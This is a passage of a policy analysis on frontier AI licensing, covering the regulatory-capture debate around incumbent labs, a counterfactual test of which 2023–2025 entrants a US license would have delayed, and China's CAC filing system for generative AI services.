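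The large companies disagreed about licensing in 2023. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was "too important not to regulate", quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. But in comments to the Commerce Department that June, Google said it preferred that existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, rather than a new department. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July. A strict license would have protected OpenAI from Meta, so incumbents had reasons to lobby against each other.

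Altman was inconsistent that spring. Eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, he warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of its rules, according to Zhang. He soon said the company had no plans to leave. A supporter of capture theory could answer that OpenAI wanted only rules it had helped to shape. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have covered only very expensive models. They apparently expected the bill to hurt them more than any trouble it caused their rivals would help them.

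On May 8, 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. This reversal does not settle whether he had supported licensing in 2023 to keep out rivals. OpenAI had far more competition by 2025, which would seem to give it more reason to want licensing. But several rivals had already trained very large models, so a license would have burdened OpenAI without removing them, whereas in 2023 it might have stopped them before they arrived. Altman may also have been adapting to a new administration that disliked regulation, or worrying more about China.

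That summer's main dispute was over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass it. Blocking state laws is different from opposing a federal license, but a company that wanted regulation to keep out rivals would have had little reason to block so many state laws. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt" and later endorsed SB 53, according to Axios. SB 53 contains almost nothing that could keep out new developers, so Anthropic's support for it is also weak evidence of regulatory capture.

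Meta was also becoming less committed to open release. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) criticizes recent moves by both Meta and OpenAI and warns of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay closed. An incumbent's view of licensing may therefore change with its business, since a company that no longer publishes its weights has less reason to oppose rules that make publication difficult.

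By July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei proposed a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. Altman wanted an American-led international body that would certify companies and countries and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of entering the market. Startups have fewer lawyers, security staff and contacts in government than the three men's companies, so they would find certification much harder.

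Hassabis's plan is the most exposed to capture if incumbents pay for the body and supply most of its experts. Altman's could create the highest barrier to entry, since a company that failed certification might lose access to whole markets. Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent" and wrote that outside testing should produce standards "to feed into policy". This process might produce good standards, but it might also make incumbents' methods mandatory for every developer.

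In December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds Microsoft. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove that their safety measures work before building more capable systems. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might just want to block new competitors. Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

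Anthropic has the most consistent record of the five, so it is the best test of the accusation. It kept asking for regulation after the White House turned against it. Its proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself would probably slow the leaders most, including Anthropic. Its thresholds for revenue and research spending might also miss Moonshot and Z.ai, which could be its closest Chinese rivals. A company drafting rules mainly to stop competitors would have made sure to include them. But Anthropic's proposals would cover most well-funded American challengers, and they would be hardest on companies that cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

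The lobbying had not produced a federal law by early December. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's latest proposals. Congress was clearly not doing whatever the companies asked, but an agency could be easier to influence, especially years after its creation, when few people besides the companies it licenses still follow the details of its testing rules.

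## Which entrants of 2023 to 2025 a license would have stopped

A US license in force from January 2024 would probably not have kept any of ten well-known entrants out of frontier development. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would have delayed four of them, and a stricter version would also have stopped Meta from publishing the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek and Moonshot would not have needed a license, because they trained their models with less compute than the threshold.

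This exercise probably understates the harm to entry, since it covers only companies that did enter.

### The two licenses

Both versions cover any model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP that its developer offers to Americans after January 1, 2024. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave 10^26 FLOP as its example, but the lower threshold is a harder test, since only one of the ten is publicly known to have passed 10^26 by the end of 2025.

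Under the deployment license, a company tests whether the finished model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and whether it shows signs that it could escape human control. The company then gives the agency the results and a written policy stating which results would stop a release, and waits for a decision.

Under the development license, the company also needs permission before it starts training. It must protect the weights against criminal gangs and disloyal employees (roughly level 3 on RAND's scale) for as long as anyone uses the model.

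Companies published few of their dangerous-capability tests in 2024, so the best public sign that a company was ready to apply for a license is a written safety policy in place when it released its model. This sign is imperfect, because a company can test carefully without a policy or ignore the one it has.

Each entrant gets one of five results:

- **Not covered:** its model was below the threshold, or it had not released one.
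- **Admitted:** it would have received a license with little or no delay.
- **Delayed:** it could have qualified, but only after months of extra work.
- **Excluded:** it could not have met a condition, whatever it spent.
- **Out of reach:** it trains abroad and could have continued there whatever the agency decided.

### The ten entrants

The compute figures are estimates from Epoch AI and its database *Compute-intensive models*, and several are rough. For most companies, the table shows the first model that would have needed a license, or a leading model that would not have.

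| Entrant | Country | Entry | Money | Model | Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Safety policy at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | 2023 | About €500 million by the end of 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Closed | None |
| Inflection | US | 2022 | About $1.5 billion by mid-2023 | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | About 1.0 × 10^25 | Closed | Voluntary White House commitments |
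| Meta | US | 2023 | Advertising profits | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Open | Seoul commitments, no policy yet |
| xAI | US | 2023 | $12 billion raised in 2024 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Closed | Seoul commitments, no policy yet |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 2023 | Parent company | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | Open | None |
| Amazon | US | 2023 | Parent company | Nova Pro, December 2024 | 6.0 × 10^24 | Closed | Seoul commitments, no policy yet |
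| DeepSeek | China | 2023 | Its founder's hedge fund | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Open | None |
| Moonshot | China | 2023 | More than $1 billion in 2024 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Open | None |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | US | 2024 | $2 billion in 2025 alone | None by the end of 2025 | Unknown | – | None |
| Thinking Machines | US | 2025 | $2 billion in 2025 | No large model of its own by the end of 2025 | Unknown | – | None |

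In the Seoul commitments, made at an AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised, among other things, to publish a frontier safety policy. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Three of the ten entrants are among the twelve: Meta, Amazon and xAI.

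All three were late in writing their policies. METR (2025) had counted the same twelve companies in March 2025, when xAI's policy was still a draft, but METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three, which lead the field today, were therefore the best prepared to apply for a license when Llama 3.1 and Grok-2 came out that summer. Even an agency that treated every company equally could have approved them while the newcomers were still writing their first policies.

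| Entrant | Deployment license | Development license | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Delayed | Out of reach | It trained in Europe but wanted American customers |
| Inflection | Delayed | Delayed | Its model was almost exactly at the threshold |
| Meta | Delayed | Excluded, for open release only | It could not guard weights that it had published |
| xAI | Delayed | Delayed | It had no safety policy |
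| Alibaba | Not covered until September 2025, then out of reach | Same | Qwen3-Max probably crossed the threshold |
| Amazon | Not covered | Not covered | Too little compute |
| DeepSeek | Not covered | Not covered | Too little compute |
| Moonshot | Not covered | Not covered | Too little compute |
| SSI | Not covered | Delayed if a training run crossed the threshold | It had released nothing |
| Thinking Machines | Not covered | Not covered | It had trained no large model |

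None of the ten entrants counts as admitted. A lenient agency might have approved Meta quickly, because Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 helped people plan chemical and biological attacks and had found no significant effect. But the agency would also have wanted tests of versions that users had fine-tuned, and a policy for what to do if the results were bad.

The development license would have stopped only Meta's open release. Meta could still have trained the model and used it in its own apps. It could also have published the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nvidia and the research program AI Singapore both built models on that smaller version, so some of the benefits of open release would have remained.

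The cost of a license would have been a more serious problem for Mistral. It reportedly spent less than €20 million on training Mistral Large, about half of the lowest estimate for a year's compliance with a frontier license. It could have avoided the license by cutting its compute by about a tenth, but only until July 2024, when it released a model that used about twice as much. More likely, it would have sold Mistral Large in Europe while it prepared an application for a US license.

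### xAI had money but no safety policy

Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, according to *The frontier* (2026), an anonymous guide to the industry. It could easily have paid for a license, but it lacked the paperwork and perhaps some of the testing behind it.

Grok-1.5, from March 2024, probably took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch AI's figure is a guess. Grok-2, released in August 2024, would have been the first xAI model to need a license. xAI trained Grok-3 on a cluster of 100,000 chips, using about 15 times as much compute as it used for Grok-2, and released it on February 17, 2025.

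A week earlier, xAI (2025) had published a draft safety policy. It applied only to models "not currently in development", which left out Grok-3, and xAI promised an updated version within three months. The company missed that deadline, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project (cited in Çelebi, 2025). In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had promised in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risks (Fortune, 2025). xAI (2025) finally published its policy on August 20.

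If xAI had needed this policy for a license and had written it no faster, Grok-2 would have come out a year late, Grok-3 six months late and Grok 4 six weeks late. These are upper limits, because a company will usually write a document sooner if it cannot sell its product without it. xAI (2025) published a new version of its policy on December 31, 2025, the day before California's SB 53 began to require one, which is some evidence that it would have written the first version sooner too. A delay of two to four months for Grok-2 is a reasonable guess.

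The agency might also have rejected xAI's policy of August 2025. xAI proposed to judge the risk of losing control of a model with a test called MASK, and to release any model that was dishonest less than half the time on it. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause catastrophe. An agency that agreed would have required xAI to design better tests, which takes longer than writing a policy.

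Soon after publishing its safety policy, xAI broke the policy's terms by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The voluntary system imposed no penalty, but a licensing agency could have fined xAI or suspended the model. After 2025, the company would therefore have been more likely to lose a license than to be denied one.

A development license would have added the cost of idle chips. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips unused for 90 days would have cost xAI about $430 million, or 7 percent of one of its two funding rounds in 2024. The cost would have been lower if the company had used the chips for experiments or to run its existing models, as it could have.

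The history of SSI suggests that investors would not have lost patience before the agency did. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded SSI in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. In 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with no product and no revenue, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that by August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and still had not unveiled a product. Nvidia had bought a stake a month earlier, and SSI said the investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

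Musk could probably also have persuaded investors to wait a few months, but an unknown founder might not have. The test of ten entrants is most likely to miss companies started by unknown founders.

### DeepSeek trained abroad with little compute

DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason through problems, in January 2025. Anyone could download the weights of both.

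Neither model came near the threshold. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI prefers a chip-based estimate of V3's training compute, 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if DeepSeek had used its chips unusually efficiently, the total would have been about 7.6 × 10^24. Training R1 from V3 added about 6 × 10^23. A regulator who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would have put V3 at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, so the law would need to specify which parameters count.

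According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or a little under two months. The report puts the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The cluster had about a fiftieth as many chips as the one xAI used for Grok-3.

A capability threshold would have covered V3, which was much better than GPT-4. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which used GPT-4 as its example, might have covered it too. But DeepSeek did not need American permission to train the model or American customers to pay for it. It could have ignored a licensing law and uploaded the weights, as it did anyway. The only approval it needed was China's, to offer its chatbot to the Chinese public.

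So the license would have delayed Llama 3.1, then the leading American open-weight model, but not its strongest new competitor. Even without a license, the United States ended up with no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, according to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China. Some companies are trying to fill the gap. In October 2026, the startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, with about $800 million of backing from Nvidia. A license that applied to American open-weight models but could not reach foreign ones would make filling the gap harder.

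### What a US license could do about foreign models

An American agency could not inspect a training run in Hangzhou or recall weights that people had already downloaded. But the government could restrict a foreign developer's access to American customers, hosting, chips and model output.

A licensing law could make it illegal to offer an unlicensed model to Americans. This would work best against closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, because the developer has to run them itself and could lose its American customers at once. Mistral would probably have applied for a license to keep its American customers.

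So far the government has been cautious about closing the market. In June 2026, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' software that uses its models, but the order does not apply to private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, 2026, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*). A licensing law would have forced the government to decide whether to ban the models for everyone.

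A blacklist may not do much against open weights. Z.ai is already on the list and Americans can still download its models, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access to a company's technology. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, a US developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

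The agency could forbid American cloud companies and download sites from carrying unlicensed models. Large hosts would obey, and most businesses would then find a foreign model less convenient. A company that ran the weights on its own computers would be much harder to catch. The committees examined the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that much of their use across the economy is hard to track. Anyone can modify a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product.

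In 2024, Nvidia built its NVLM-D model on Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, and its additional training used less than 1 percent of the compute that Alibaba had used. A licensing law would have to specify whether the result counted as an American model or a Chinese one.

A section of the Senate's defense bill for 2027 would stop the Defense Department from using ten Chinese developers' models, or models that others derive from them by fine-tuning, merging or copying their outputs. Another bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would cover software throughout the federal government that relies on such models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that neither bill had become law by mid-October, and expects that such rules could also discourage use by contractors and regulated industries.

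Export controls on chips are the closest thing the United States has to a development license for foreign developers, because the government can refuse permission before training starts. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened them by restricting chip sales to data centers in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and requiring new licenses for five other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*).

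These controls can make training slower and more expensive, but DeepSeek used only 2,048 chips, so a capable developer may not need many. Chinese companies can also train on Chinese chips, as Meituan has done. The rule depends on who owns or controls a customer, not on whether the customer tests its models. The government could in principle sell chips to foreign developers that passed safety tests, but a Chinese company would be unlikely to let American officials examine its models.

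Distillation is training a model on the answers of a better one. The committees say that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models in this way. If they are right, an agency could slow Chinese developers by requiring licensed American companies to block bulk copying. Anthropic did so voluntarily in October 2026. It said its measures had cut the reasoning that others could extract by 90 to 99 percent, but had also reduced its revenue and inconvenienced honest users. Zhou notes Anthropic's warning that copying will move to other companies' models unless they adopt similar defenses, and a license condition could solve that problem. The condition would also make it harder for any American startups that relied on distillation to catch up cheaply.

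Together, these measures could take away much of a foreign developer's American business and slow its next model. They would not make it meet American safety standards, and it would still count among the world's frontier developers.

### Exits without a license

Inflection's case shows why not every exit should be blamed on regulation. In November 2023 the company announced Inflection-2, which it trained on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips and called the second most capable language model in the world. On March 7, 2024, it released Inflection-2.5, which by its own account reached more than 94 percent of GPT-4's average performance with 40 percent of the compute. The hiring deal with Microsoft followed less than two weeks later.

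It is unclear whether Inflection-2.5 would have needed a license. The company said it used 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute, which implies about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch AI assumes at least 10^25 because the model performed better than Inflection-2. If it had needed a license, even a two-week review would have delayed its release until after the team had left.

If the license had taken effect in January 2024, Inflection would have given up its place at the frontier within three months, while its application was pending, and almost everyone would have wrongly called it the first company that licensing stopped. It had raised about $1.5 billion, which would have covered the license but not a much longer competition with OpenAI and Google.

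A company can also fall behind without being bought. Reka, an American startup, came close to the threshold in April 2024 with Reka Core, which was trained with roughly 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its main release of 2025 was an update of a much smaller model, according to *LLM Landscape Catalog*, an anonymous and not very reliable index.

One of the four companies that the deployment license would have delayed left on its own almost immediately. The test covers too few companies to give a reliable failure rate, but this suggests that the cost of keeping up threatened entrants in 2024 more than a well-run license would have.

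### Stricter and looser standards

The results depend more on the threshold and on the rules for open weights than on the choice between the two licenses.

| Change to the license | Effect on the ten entrants |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Only xAI is covered, starting with Grok-3 |
| Threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Amazon is delayed; Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek's R1 are covered but out of reach |
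| Any model as capable as GPT-4 | As above, and DeepSeek-V3 is covered too |
| The agency accepts a company's test results without a written policy | Meta is probably admitted, and perhaps the other three delayed companies |
| A developer can publish weights once the agency finds no severe risk | Meta is delayed, not excluded |
| Security must stop the most capable governments | Every American company above the threshold is excluded, including the incumbents |

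Lowering the threshold would increase the agency's work more than its control over developers. At 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the license would cover R1 but not V3, the model R1 was built from. It would also cover AI Singapore's SEA-LION v3, the smaller Llama 3.1 model with about 1 percent more training. The agency would have to review a regional language model, while the Chinese developers it was worried about would not apply for a license.

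Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt every entrant except xAI, which has the weakest record on safety policies among them. For supporters of licensing, this is a good result, because it exempts companies with small training budgets and xAI could afford to comply.

The number of American frontier developers would have depended mostly on how the agency treated xAI. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, is one of the five largest frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If the agency had told xAI in early 2024 exactly which tests and documents were required, xAI would probably have applied within months. If the agency had kept rejecting xAI's policies without saying what would be enough, it could have delayed Grok-2 and Grok-3 until late 2025, and by then xAI's investors might have moved their money to a company that already had a license. In that case,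 four to six companies would now be within about six months of the best model, instead of five to seven.

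## China's filing system for generative AI and the number of approved services

China requires official approval before a company offers most generative AI services to the public, and it had approved 1,245 of them by the end of October 2026. Some Chinese startups have stopped training the largest models since 2023, but price competition and a shortage of money explain this better than the approval system does. But the system mostly tests for forbidden content, which is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, so an American frontier license could be a lot harder to get.

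### What the law requires

The main rules are the Interim Measures, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on August 15. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company can train a model without needing permission under these rules.

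Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, a category broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. China had required providers of recommendation systems to file their algorithms since March 2022. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published the first 30 filings that August, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Carnegie Endowment (2022).

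Formally, this filing is closer to registration than to a license. The older rules that Article 17 relies on let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts, according to the Guangzhou government's guide to filing. Article 23 of the Measures deals separately with services that need an administrative permit, which suggests that a filing is legally less than a permit. But the authorities also run a second procedure for large models, which the guide describes as a filing for going online. In practice, the second filing is very similar to a deployment license, because a company has to complete it before a public launch and the CAC can refuse it.

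The penalties are fairly mild. Where no other law sets a punishment, officials can warn a provider, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or if the violation is serious.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) separates full filing from a lighter procedure called registration (*dengji*). The CAC (2026) explains in its latest announcement that a product only has to register with the local office if it calls an already filed model through an API, a connection to a model running on someone else's computers. Other companies, including those that fine-tune a model or run one themselves, need the full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from the consultancy AppInChina.

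### From application to filing number

Suppose Newco, the hypothetical entrant, were a Shanghai company with its own chatbot. Its application would go through four steps:

1. Newco assesses its model and training data, or pays an outside firm to do it. Senior managers responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal affairs sign the report.
2. It applies to the Shanghai office of the CAC, which announced in April 2024 that it was accepting filings, according to Mok (2024). The file includes the assessment, a list of blocked keywords, the test questions and the rules that Newco's staff followed when labeling data.
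3. The Shanghai office reviews the file and forwards it to the national CAC, which makes the final decision, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of an article in *Wired*.
4. The CAC adds the service to its public list. Newco must then display the model's name and filing number in the product or on its details page.

Newco has to assess its model again after an important upgrade, but it can do this in-house. The CAC's announcement for September and October 2026 lists only one service that changed its filing details. Chinese developers release new models often, so most upgrades probably go out under an existing filing. An incumbent can therefore improve its chatbot without the long wait that an entrant faces before its first launch. Salvador's scheme, by contrast, would make incumbents apply again for every frontier model.

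### What the tests measure

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards issued the first detailed test requirements in February 2024, in a document called TC260-003, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It keeps the same main numbers, according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

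| What the company tests | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
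| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and should update the question banks monthly. It cannot use a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

An answer is acceptable if it avoids all 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting violence, or spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

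A model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question. It should answer questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The developer therefore has to train it to discuss these subjects in an approved way, which is harder than blocking them.

These numbers make the outcome easier to predict than it would be under a vague safety standard. If 92 percent of a model's answers are acceptable, it has about a 99 percent chance of passing a 1,000-question test. At 88 percent, the chance is about 3 percent. Newco could run the test itself to estimate its model's score and keep training until the model passed. But it would not know whether officials would ask different questions or judge the answers more strictly.

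The test is this precise because it allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. A license meant to prevent AI from helping with biological weapons could not allow so many failures, and showing that failures are very rare takes many more attempts.

TC260-003 also allows a company that does not meet a requirement to explain how another method achieves the same effect, or to submit a plan for meeting the requirement later. If the CAC accepts such explanations, an entrant does not have to copy the incumbents' methods.

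Those incumbents did help write the rules. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai) are among the organizations that drafted the 2024 document. The drafters of the 2025 standard include DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. At least one successful entrant therefore gained a say in the standards within two years, which would be surprising if the established companies had used them to keep out rivals.

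### Waits and refusals

A full filing seems to take two to six months. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions, a less reliable source, gives three to six months for a filing and two to three months for a registration.

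If a model would sell evenly over 180 days, a developer that waits two months for approval loses a third of those sales, and one that waits four months loses two-thirds. A Chinese developer can make up some of the lost sales by selling abroad while it waits. The Measures also contain no rule on publishing a model's weights, so a developer can build a reputation by doing so before its chatbot is approved at home.

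Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31, when the first approvals came through. SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax opened theirs at about the same time. Because the leading companies all had to wait, the delay gave none of them much of an advantage.

The best-known long delay involves a foreign company, Apple, which launched its set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, in the United States in October 2024. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that the application in China had stalled at the CAC amid trade tensions with Washington. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that approval came in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's reported partners. That filing covered only iPhones. Apple gained a separate listing for tablets and laptops in November and planned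 its first consumer release for December (EconoTimes, 2026). If politics did cause the delay, Apple could not have shortened it with better test results, and an American agency could delay a foreign applicant in the same way.

The CAC announces approvals but not refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it turns companies down. Some applicants probably withdraw or keep revising their models without getting a formal refusal.

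Companies that skip the procedure take a risk. An app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in 2023, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). In the first stage of a campaign in 2026, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, according to a monthly bulletin from Merits & Tree (2026), another law firm. This is more than ten times the number of filed services. But the campaign covered many kinds of violation, so skipping the filing may not have been the problem with most of these products.

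### The number of approved services

The number of filed services has grown almost twentyfold since the end of 2023. The first figures in the table come from a CAC report, as summarized in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). The registrations for 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, the total for March 2025 from Xinhua (2025), and the totals for the end of that year from MLex (2026). The figures for February and April 2026 are earlier totals plus the new approvals that Digital Policy Alert recorded for January–February and March–April. The business news service Yicai reported the totals for June and August, and the last row comes from the CAC.

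| End of | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | First approvals | – |
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC approved about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October 2026 it approved 133, or about 15 a week. An American agency that licensed every training run above 10^25 FLOP would get about one application a week in 2028. So the number of applications need not cause long queues, at least if the tests are as standardized as China's.

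These totals overstate how many services are still running. Since the end of 2024, each new total has equaled the previous one plus the new approvals, so the CAC does not seem to subtract services that have closed.

Registrations are now growing faster than filings. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, compared with 133 new filings. More companies may be building on somebody else's model because training is expensive, or because registration is quicker. The counts don't show which reason is correct, but the second would matter for licensing. If building on a licensed model is much easier than getting a license for one's own, some companies that might have developed models will use licensed ones instead.

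### From services to frontier developers

Very few of the companies behind these services train frontier models. One company can file several services, and many filings are for models that a company adapted from someone else's. The number of filings is therefore a poor measure of the number of developers.

| What the count includes | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New generative AI companies in China | 55,000 | First half of 2026 |
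| Filed services | 1,245 | October 2026 |
| Registered applications | 955 | October 2026 |
| Chinese companies that make competitive models | Dozens | 2026 |
| Chinese companies that have trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP | At least 4 | Late 2026 |
| Chinese companies within about six months of the best model | 0 to 2 | Late 2026 |

MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new companies in six months. The filing system recorded 1,245 filings in three years. Most of the new companies probably sell applications or services, and many may never launch a product that needs a filing. But the gap between the two figures is so large that the filings cannot show how many small companies the procedure discouraged.

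The group of leading startups has shrunk. In 2024, Chinese investors and journalists often spoke of six "AI tigers": Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. In January 2025, 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that it would stop training the largest models. Baichuan turned to medicine and released a medical model in the autumn of 2025. Merits & Tree's bulletin for that October lists it alongside new general-purpose models from MiniMax and Baidu.

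This narrowing was limited to the best-funded startups of 2023. DeepSeek, which was not one of the six, became better known than any of them, and large companies such as Meituan started training their own models. On Epoch AI's list, the number of Chinese companies with a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP rose from zero in 2023 to at least four.

### Why some startups stopped

The filing system is unlikely to have caused either exit. Baichuan was among the first companies to get approval, in August 2023, and helped draft the 2024 test requirements. 01.AI helped draft the 2025 standard, which came out a few months after Lee's announcement. Both companies knew the rules well, and neither is publicly known to have had trouble with them. The other four startups faced the same procedure and kept training large models.

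Price competition is a much better explanation. In May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free. Prices that low leave little to pay for training. Alibaba and Baidu could fund training from their other businesses, but startups had to raise more from investors. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET describes the competition as "cutthroat" and for that reason doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts.

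Private funding was also scarcer than in the United States. Private investors put about 105 billion yuan ($15 billion) into Chinese AI companies across 696 deals in 2024, according to a later guide by Han Kun. The average deal was about $21 million, which is far too little for a frontier developer. xAI alone raised $12 billion that year. Moonshot and Zhipu each raised billions of yuan in single rounds, and Zhipu raised about HK$31 billion ($4 billion) more in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. This funding may help explain why they are still training large models, although investors may also have chosen them because they were already ahead.

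American export controls on chips raised the cost of training for every Chinese developer. This probably hurt startups more than companies like Alibaba, which had their own data centers. But DeepSeek and Moonshot trained strong models with little compute. The controls worsened the shortage of money, but they alone do not explain why 01.AI stopped and Moonshot didn't.

The evidence therefore suggests that price competition and funding mattered most, followed by chips and then the filing system. This ranking applies to well-known companies with lawyers and contacts in government. An unknown startup that ran out of money during a six-month review would not appear in any of these counts.

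### How a frontier license would differ

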